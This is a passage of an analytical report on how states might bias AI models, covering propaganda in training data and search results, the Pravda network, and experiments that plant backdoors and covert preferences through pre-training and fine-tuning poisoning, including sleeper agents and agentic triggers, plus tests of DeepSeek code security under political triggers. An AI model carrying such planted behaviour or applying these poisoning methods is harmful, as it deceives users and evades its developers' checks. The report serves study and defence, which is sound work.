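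Nothing in Binance's account suggests that anyone tampered with the model inside the tool. When an intruder hijacks an AI tool, the model may be working as its vendor intended but following the intruder's instructions. The intruder gains whatever access the company gave the tool, and loses it when the company shuts them out. Other customers of the same model are unaffected. A poisoned model would behave badly for its legitimate users in every company that had installed it, and changing passwords would not help. Binance is therefore evidence that AI tools can be dangerous once an intruder is inside a company, but not that a state can bias a shared model.

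Segal also pointed out that an engineer who suspects an interviewer is fake has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search. He stressed that he didn't know whether this had happened at Binance. The same incentive would help an intruder who used fake interviews to target staff at any vendor, including an AI vendor.

### Reach, selectivity, stealth and economic effect

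| Incident | Reach | Selectivity | Time before discovery | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Businesses across Ukraine, then multinationals | None in the final attack | About ten weeks for the hidden code, minutes for the attack | About $10 billion, by the White House's estimate |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies | Almost nine months | Mainly investigation, repair and legal costs |
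| XZ Utils | Test and fast-moving versions of Linux | Usable only by the holder of a secret key | Five weeks | No known losses beyond repair work |
| Binance | One company | A few engineers close to the wallets | About eight weeks for the intrusion, minutes for the theft | $6.3 billion stolen, with some effect on the exchange's customers |

Only NotPetya caused broad economic damage, and it was also the most conspicuous of the four attacks because it did so by stopping ships, factories and payments. Binance's hackers likewise stayed hidden only until they started taking money. The SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden longest because they did not disrupt their victims' business. None of the four attacks caused economic damage while staying hidden, though this comparison includes only attacks that somebody detected.

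An intruder with hidden access can also quickly change how they use it. The M.E.Doc intruders had the access they needed to spy on selected targets, but used it for indiscriminate destruction. The SolarWinds intruders could perhaps have disrupted thousands of networks at once, though they would have lost their source of intelligence. A government with hidden access to an AI vendor would have a similar choice.

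None of the four operations had to persuade anybody, an advantage that a manipulated model may lack. NotPetya scrambled computers without their owners' consent, and Binance's signing service approved transfers that no authorised person wanted. When a model recommends the wrong supplier, buyers still have to take its advice, unless an agent does the buying.

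## State media and the Pravda network in AI training data and search results

A state can reach AI models without breaking into a vendor, by publishing material on the open web that enters their training data and search results. Often the influence is a by-product of a government controlling its country's media to influence its own citizens, because AI models learn from what those media publish. In other cases, someone floods the web with material that seems meant for the models themselves. Researchers have documented the by-product much better than the deliberate campaigns.

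### State-scripted news in Chinese training data

*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, reports six linked studies, five of them about China. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long overlaps in wording with news they could trace to the Chinese state. That news consisted of about 531,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

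About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, overlapped with the state's articles. The share was higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the topic. The paper reports that the 3.1 million matches are 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, but this compares wording copied anywhere on the web with the pages of a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

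Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other websites that repeated it.

Vendors of commercial models keep their training data secret, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's articles, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. If a model can complete a phrase, the phrase was probably in its training data, though it may have come from a blog post that quoted a party newspaper.

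### Effects on the answers

In the third study, the researchers started with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then asked every version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each retrained model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. The other two sets of documents had a similar but weaker effect. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version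 trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

This is the only one of the six studies that shows state media in training data causing more favourable answers, because the researchers changed the data and kept the rest of the training the same. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in a commercial model. Llama 2 was trained on the state's articles near the end of its training, and the text a model is trained on last tends to affect it most. A commercial vendor would mix the same articles into far more text.

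The fourth and fifth studies looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. If state media dominate a model's Chinese-language training data about politics, its answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers to hide which language each question had been asked in. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on China. They picked the one that came from the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions unrelated to China. With an AI model as the judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

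The researchers controlled the language of each question, so they can be confident that the language changed the answer, but less confident about why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, with or without government scripts. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, though not about Britain or the United States. This pattern matches the line Chinese state media take, but it could also reflect wider opinion.

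The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models tended to answer questions about it in its own language compared with English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. But the pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in those languages, which rules out the simplest alternative, that models are just more positive in some languages. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all six together. Their case is strongest for China, where the experiment provides a mechanism.

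The models in these studies are now old. The answers about China date from November 2023 to September 2024, and the memorisation test and 37-country comparison date from January and February 2025. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the core studies on current models. He reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, by his count (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model he tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese vendor must also follow censorship rules, was the most favourable in both languages.

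The current models also completed the state's phrases far more often than the older ones. But larger models generally memorise more of everything, so this doesn't show that state media now make up a larger share of the training data.

Choosing a model from a friendly country may offer little protection. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested open-weight models, including some adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users, on Russian disinformation. The mix of training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question mattered more than the country a model was meant for.

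### Why state media are so common in the data

Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Chinese officials wrote the scripts for Chinese newspaper readers, and some of the articles are older than any chatbot. The articles ended up in training data because they were numerous and free to collect. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank, makes the same point about state outlets in Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China. Leading newspapers in democracies usually have good commercial reasons to charge for access or block the programs that collect text for AI vendors, but this leaves state media with a larger share of the text that is still freely available.

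This kind of influence can also affect several vendors at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models leaned in the same direction, presumably because they were trained on much of the same text from the Chinese web. A firm that used both vendors as a precaution would still get answers that leaned that way.

### A network with hardly any readers

The Pravda network looks much more like a campaign aimed at AI models. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) links its websites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose owner has ties to the Russian-backed government there. The sites almost exclusively republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages.

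The main evidence of the network's purpose is that it publishes so much for so few readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. One of its main English sites had about 955 visitors a month. An operation this large makes little sense for so few human readers, so search engines and AI models are the likelier audience. Alternatively, the people behind it may be paid by volume and not care much who reads the articles.

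NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist who lives in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that he was involved in running the Pravda network.

Better evidence of intent comes from another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions for supporting Kremlin disinformation. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 of the agency's internal documents, written between 2023 and 2026. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, the documents set out plans for websites that would influence search engines and chatbots,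 including imitations of Wikipedia. A project for Germany was to have about 200,000 pages. At least three of the planned sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents show that an organisation close to the Russian state planned to influence AI models. They are weaker evidence that it succeeded, since some are project proposals, and contractors tend to overpromise.

### The dispute over the 33% figure

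Most of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from a March 2025 NewsGuard report, which tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat 15 false claims the network had spread. NewsGuard prompted each chatbot on each claim in three ways: an innocent question, a prompt that assumed the claim was true and asked for details, and a "malign" request designed to produce false information, sometimes with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

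A typical user would run into these claims much less often, because NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods it already knew were circulating. The 33% figure also does not isolate the Pravda network's own effect, because the network had copied its claims from other outlets, where a chatbot could have found them too. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's articles. The trick questions explain only part of the result. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the report, told the German broadcaster DW that innocent and leading questions had also produced false answers.

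Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure ones, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with those that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each several times from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim. 8% linked to the Pravda network, but only four answers used those links to support a falsehood.

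Nearly all the links appeared when the researchers asked about narrow details that hardly anyone except the Pravda network had covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds. If the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, they argue, its links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

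I think this is right about the broad questions and less convincing about the narrow ones.

A campaign can create a data void by inventing a detailed story that nobody else has reported, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that some voids may be artificial. In such a case, the chatbot cites the Pravda network because reliable coverage is lacking, but it can do so only because the campaign published the story. Their sample was also small, with 416 answers to only 13 questions, so the results may not apply to other questions.

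Both tests mostly measured retrieval. In NewsGuard's test, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report came out. The article was too recent for the model to have learned it in training.

A third test found very few citations of the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages. About 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state. The rate was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for those that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network, and the others went to outlets such as RT and Sputnik. Citations are a looser measure than repeated falsehoods, because a chatbot may cite RT simply to report what the Russian government claims.

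### Tests from the second half of 2026

In the largest test so far, published in December 2026 as *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to propaganda-based questions agreed with a Kremlin narrative, and the rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

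Other tests had less reassuring results, partly because they used harder questions. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, six chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. They failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results failed more often. A failure rate of one in four looks worse in isolation than it is, because most people's alternative is a search engine.

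The think tank Demos asked AI chatbots questions based on articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company. The chatbots gave about 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected the claims.

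OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI had since retired and that only developers could use. The first point is fair, but the second is less reassuring because developers build models into other companies' products.

### What the DFRLab found in Common Crawl

Tests of chatbots reveal little about their training data. In April 2026, DFRLab instead examined what Common Crawl had archived. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. But each monthly release of Common Crawl contains around 2 billion items, and a vendor may filter out much of what it downloads. The low November 2024 figure also casts doubt on NewsGuard's March 2025 statement that 3.6 million of the network's articles were "now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems".

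The DFRLab tested whether propaganda archived by Common Crawl had entered a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large open-weight model, the opening sentence of known articles. The model completed a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model had also memorised a press release for a documentary from China's state broadcaster. The release had appeared on websites belonging to Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media content under other names.

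The DFRLab found no trace of two other operations in the model. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but the model could not reproduce any of the text that the DFRLab tried. Glassbridge's own news pages did not reach the model either, because Common Crawl had saved them without their text.

The DFRLab could not run a meaningful test for the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. Its prediction that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore stronger than its evidence. Doppelgänger's 10,000 pages apparently had no effect on the one model tested. But a model can pick up a general slant from articles it cannot recite, so failing to recite them doesn't prove that they had no effect. The DFRLab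 also cites a laboratory finding that 250 malicious documents can be enough to compromise a model, but making a model misbehave in a test is different from changing its account of a war that thousands of other sources describe.

### Politics and purchases

These tests all concern political claims, mostly about Ukraine or the Chinese government. None measured whether a model recommended a different supplier, valued a company differently or changed what people bought. The closest evidence comes from a small side study by Waight and colleagues on countries' official vaccination schedules, which suggested that public health institutions can also influence models through what they publish.

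Companies are trying to influence purchases through chatbots' answers. Nilsson-Julien describes a growing industry called generative engine optimisation, which produces and edits online content so that chatbots will present a client's brand favourably. Demos warned that a state could use the same methods, though it did not accuse any of these firms of working for one. The industry's growth suggests that its clients expect a return, though they may be mistaken.

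The political results give some hints about how a commercial campaign might go. The lean in Waight and colleagues' studies was strongest in the language of the state's own media, so a government's domestic news would reach relatively few of the foreign buyers it hoped to win. A campaign aimed at search results might do better. Thousands of journalists cover the war in Ukraine, but an obscure industrial component may have only a handful of web pages about it, so a few planted pages would face little competition. Nobody has yet tested this with a large, systematic audit like the one Greene and Shapiro ran on propaganda.

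### Correcting search results and correcting training

A vendor that finds a bad source in its chatbot's search results can block the website, and the next answer will no longer draw on it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Microsoft's search summaries had got wrong, the search engine stopped producing summaries for them. Google told NPR that some of its answers had already changed. These repairs are quick but limited. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding web addresses, and that the falsehoods remain available from the outlets it copies.

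Training is much harder to undo because a model doesn't store each article separately. Every document slightly adjusts the same enormous set of numbers, so its effect is mixed with those of all the others. Deleting an article from the web doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The DFRLab considers full retraining, which is very expensive, the only real remedy. Cheaper fixes, such as further post-training on better answers, may hide the problem. Waight and colleagues give the example of a vendor that secretly translates every question before answering it, which would remove the differences between languages but not the influence of state media.

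It is easier to keep the material out of the training data in the first place. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open-weight model for European languages whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. A list of banned websites works well against a network whose addresses are known, but it would have missed most of the Chinese text that Waight and colleagues traced, because 88% of the matching documents were not on any known government or news site. A vendor could instead search for the state's wording, as those researchers did, but that would also catch independent newspapers that quoted a Chinese official to disagree with him.

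## Experiments that planted preferences and hidden behaviour in models

Researchers can use a web archive to show that propaganda has probably reached a model's training data. To measure how much propaganda it takes to change the model's answers, and whether the vendor's later training reverses the change, they have to plant the text themselves. Several teams have done so since 2024, nearly always with models much smaller than the ones people use.

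### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into each model's pre-training data to give it a backdoor that would make it produce gibberish after a particular phrase but write normally otherwise. They measured the effect with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 makes the writing noticeably worse. A hundred documents were too few to install the backdoor, but with 250 the phrase raised the score by more than 200 in models of every size.

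In this experiment, diluting the 250 altered documents with more clean text made almost no difference to whether the attack worked. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the documents made up 0.00016% of its training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The dilution may have mattered so little because larger models learn more from each example. Researchers had expected the danger to shrink as models grew. They had usually measured data poisoning as a share of the training text, and developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who had to alter 0.1% of it would need far more documents for a larger model.

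The number of altered examples also mattered more than their share of the training data for two other backdoors. One switched a model from English to German. The other made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. The researchers planted it through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Using a hundred times as many clean examples barely changed how often the backdoor worked.

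Gibberish was convenient for the main experiment because the researchers could measure it in a model before any post-training. It is also about the easiest thing a model can learn to produce. A model that covertly favours one country's suppliers has to recognise when a choice of supplier comes up and then write a plausible recommendation. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said in its summary that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety guardrails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

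When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the altered examples. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

### Boeing or Airbus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of commercial steering, reported in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained small models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to favour Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna, or Citroen over Renault. The planted text, short comparisons that praised the first company in each pair, made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of each model's pre-training data.

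To measure preference, the researchers took company comparisons that the model had not seen in training, swapped the two company names, and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means the model always favoured the planted company. Models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%, so the effect of planting is the difference between the scores of an altered model and an unaltered one of the same size.

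The researchers took this measurement twice. The first time was straight after pre-training. The second was after instruction tuning, the early part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests and answers. The instruction tuning contained no planted text. At the highest dose, the planted text shifted the scores as follows:

| Parameters | Shift after pre-training | Shift after instruction tuning | Share remaining |
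|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Pre-training shifted every model by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed much more of that shift from the larger models. The largest ended up at 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its unaltered counterpart. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

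At lower doses, the shift was smaller, but the models kept a larger share of it. At the lowest dose, about 60% remained in the smallest model and about 20% in the largest. By then the dose hardly mattered in the largest model. Its score had moved by 2.3 points at the lowest dose and 2.6 at the highest, which used a hundred times as much planted text. The researchers also tried the highest dose in three formats, and with one of them the effect in the largest model disappeared.

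Before instruction tuning, the lowest dose had shifted the largest model by 11.2 points and the smallest by only 3.0. Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share of the training text and trained bigger models on more text, so the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. If the amount of planted text matters more than its share, as the gibberish experiment suggests, the largest model should have shifted more even if bigger models are no easier to influence.

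### Conflicting evidence on later training

Other experiments give reasons to doubt that post-training would entirely remove a planted preference from a frontier model, though it might if the trend in the table continued.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) first used the three company pairs in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, as part of a set of 50 product comparisons. They altered 0.1% of the pre-training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then applied instruction tuning and preference training, in which a model learns to favour whichever of two answers to a request is marked as better. The models still leaned towards the planted products, and model size had no clear effect on how strongly. Both teams compared probabilities in much the same way, so the disagreement probably comes from the training. The two studies used different later training data and planted different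 numbers of comparisons in each model, and neither paper shows which difference mattered.

Zhang and colleagues also planted a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect after ordinary safety training. Hidden behaviour did survive safety training in the "sleeper agents" experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published earlier in 2024, and it survived more often in larger models. Hubinger's team installed the behaviour after pre-training, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data.

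*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most striking contrary result. The researchers pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text, 0.1% of which was planted to link a particular situation to a command they had chosen. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. When the situation arose, the largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of the test prompts, the middle one for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. All three were trained on the same amount of planted text, so size is more likely to explain these differences than it was to explain the company preferences. The agents almost never issued the command in other situations, and they did as well as unaltered models on ordinary tests of ability.

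The 92.7% figure overstates the backdoor's reliability. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. When they tied the command to a different kind of situation, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Writing the planted documents differently reduced the rate from 92.7% to 3.2%. The command was fixed in advance, and they did not test whether planted text could teach an agent to adapt its behaviour to the circumstances. They expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to check.

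A backdoor may last longer than a general preference because clean training examples rarely include its trigger, so training on them does little to remove it. That would explain much of the gap between the agents and the company preferences, but not why the product preferences in the 2024 experiment survived while the backdoor for harmful requests did not. It would also make it harder for a state to shift purchases over several years, because the behaviour most likely to survive would seldom appear.

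### Planting a preference in the later training itself

An insider who can alter the post-training data faces less later training that could undo the change. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on examples that covertly conveyed a liking for one target, either the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or Catholicism. The researchers filtered out references to the target, so the examples looked like ordinary short answers to unrelated questions. They then asked each model about its favourites in 50 different wordings. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, named the target between 33% and 80% of the time, depending on the target, even after the researchers deleted a tenth of the examples at random. Models fine-tuned on clean examples hardly ever named it. None of the data filters the researchers tried reliably stopped the effect.

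Larger models were again more susceptible. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, a model with 27 billion parameters adopted more of the preferences than smaller models from the same family. But the strength of the effect was hard to predict. After training on pro-Reagan data, one open-weight model named Reagan 96% of the time and another of similar size only 6%. A state trying to promote a particular supplier would need to test its data on the target model or a very similar one.

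In this experiment, unlike the gibberish one, the share of altered data mattered more than the number of examples. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 altered ones worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of altered examples. An insider might manage that for one small dataset, but probably not for all of a vendor's post-training data.

Adding clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 altered examples to make it answer in German whenever a certain cue appeared, but it never did. They then trained the original model on the same 5,000 examples plus 100,000 clean ones, and it answered in German 72% of the time with the cue and never without it.

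The researchers think the clean examples supplied a contrast, because a model cannot learn that the cue matters if every example contains it. In another test, adding clean data raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model received a particular instruction. Clarke and colleagues used only small language models, but their finding means that a vendor who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could mistake it for harmless. It also means there is no simple rule for how much altered data is enough.

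### Brand preferences that nobody planted

The Boeing and Airbus experiment used only instruction tuning, which is one of the later stages that a commercial model goes through. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) examined how the other stages affect brand preferences when nobody is trying to plant any, asking 102 models about 42 types of product and service. For 26 of these types, the brand that models most often recommended differed from the one they most often named when simply asked for a brand. For running shoes, they usually named Nike but recommended Brooks. Models from different vendors tended to recommend the same brand.

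Parikh then compared versions of three open models saved after each stage of training. Instruction tuning mostly didn't change the picks. Preference training raised the probability of the eventual favourite, relative to the better-known brand, by between 11 and 24 points, and the final stage of reinforcement learning kept it at that level. The planted company preference had shrunk to 2.6 points in the largest model after instruction tuning. The two experiments measured preference in slightly different ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a vendor's routine training could outweigh a planted preference. Routine training could also hide a planted preference that favoured the same choice.

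The preference-training data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched one set of 260,000 pairs for advice about these products and found only three in which the better answer named the models' eventual favourite. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from other AI models, which developers often use to judge which answer is better. GPT-4o had rated the data for one of the three models, and preference training moved that model's picks about 8 points towards GPT-4o's own favourites. The evidence is fairly weak, because the margin of error for that shift runs from 2 to 14 points and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

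If Parikh is right, a bias in one widely used judge could spread to other vendors' models without any brand appearing in their training data. A state that controlled such a judge would not need separate access to each vendor. Nobody in this study altered a judge on purpose, so it isn't clear how well deliberate tampering would work.

### From a preference to a purchase

The score for Boeing and Airbus measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would write if somebody asked for advice. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment that used preference training to give two models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, a negative attitude to AI. The share of altered pairs in which the models favoured the answer with that attitude rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for the first model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for the second. Yet the attitude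 carried over only partly to what the models wrote in response to new prompts. A lean of 2.6 points in sentence probabilities might therefore change very few recommendations.

People act on recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants browsed a real catalogue and chose an e-book to keep. When the researchers instructed an AI assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% of participants picked one, far more than when the assistant or a search page only listed those titles first. Participants valued their books about as much either way. Open-ended instructions to persuade are a much stronger influence than a slight preference left over from pre-training. Choosing an e-book is also a small decision that one person can make in a few minutes. Airlines spend far longer choosing between Boeing and Airbus, and they don't rely on a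 chatbot's opinion. Of the three pairs, only Citroen and Renault resembles a choice that ordinary shoppers might make with an assistant's help.

It is also unclear how these results apply to frontier models. The largest model pre-trained on planted text in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was producing gibberish. The largest used to test planted company preferences had 7 billion parameters and was trained on only about a twentieth of the text that its developers' standard recipe calls for. Vendors now often add a stage between pre-training and post-training that concentrates on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects planted material. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues proposed that vendors plant harmless backdoors in their own full-scale training runs and check which ones survive.

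## DeepSeek: what tests of a foreign vendor's model can show

Unlike researchers who plant a preference in a model themselves, someone who tests a foreign vendor's finished model has to infer any planted preference from its answers, usually without seeing the training data or knowing what the vendor intended. The best-known attempt concerns R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

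### CrowdStrike's experiment

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in areas where mistakes create security holes, such as databases, websites and encryption. The researchers told the model in its standing instructions that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a customer, a place or group, or both. In one version, the model worked "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the code's security.

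The researchers combined each of 121 versions of the instructions, including one with nothing added, with all 50 tasks. They sent every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. A second AI model scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 of the answers to check the scoring, and the second model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike downloaded R1 and ran it directly, so any filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It compared R1 with several other models but reported mainly on two unnamed Western open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and a smaller model derived from R1. With nothing added to the instructions, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives a rate of 16% for one of the Western models, so R1 was an ordinary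 coding model by this measure.

### A rise of "up to 50%"

CrowdStrike's main finding was that politically sensitive words made severe vulnerabilities up to 50% more likely. This is a relative increase, so a full 50% rise would take the share of programs with such vulnerabilities from the 19% baseline to 28.5%. The only rate CrowdStrike published for politically sensitive wording was 27.2%, for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is 8.2 points above the baseline, a relative rise of 43%.

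Some of those 8.2 points probably have nothing to do with Tibet. The *Washington Post* reported earlier results from the same research in September 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces the figures. Requests involving industrial control systems were the riskiest even when the prompt mentioned no place or group.

| Request | Vulnerable answers | Points above baseline | Relative rise |
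|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 19% | – | – |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 3.8 | 20% |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | 8.2 | 43% |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% | 23.1 | 122% |

CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the instructions. If all these figures come from the same run, R1 wrote 57 vulnerable programs for industrial control systems in general and 68 for those in Tibet. A gap of 11 in 250 could easily be due to chance. But CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. It presumably pooled all the prompts that mentioned each one, which would be a much stronger test, but it didn't publish those rates.

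Uren suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, and asked what had happened with Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the control system. More importantly, CrowdStrike gave no figures for how the same words affected the Western models' code, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. The team tested two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five answers per task for each, and saw no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. A hundred answers per phrase are too few to detect an eight-point rise reliably, and the team's AI judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for an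 increase. The team also noted that it had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

### Sabotage or side effect

Politicians and policy groups quickly treated the study as evidence about Beijing. FDD (2025) wrote that China's leading models "don't simply follow the Communist Party line — they act on it". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, told Politico that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security.

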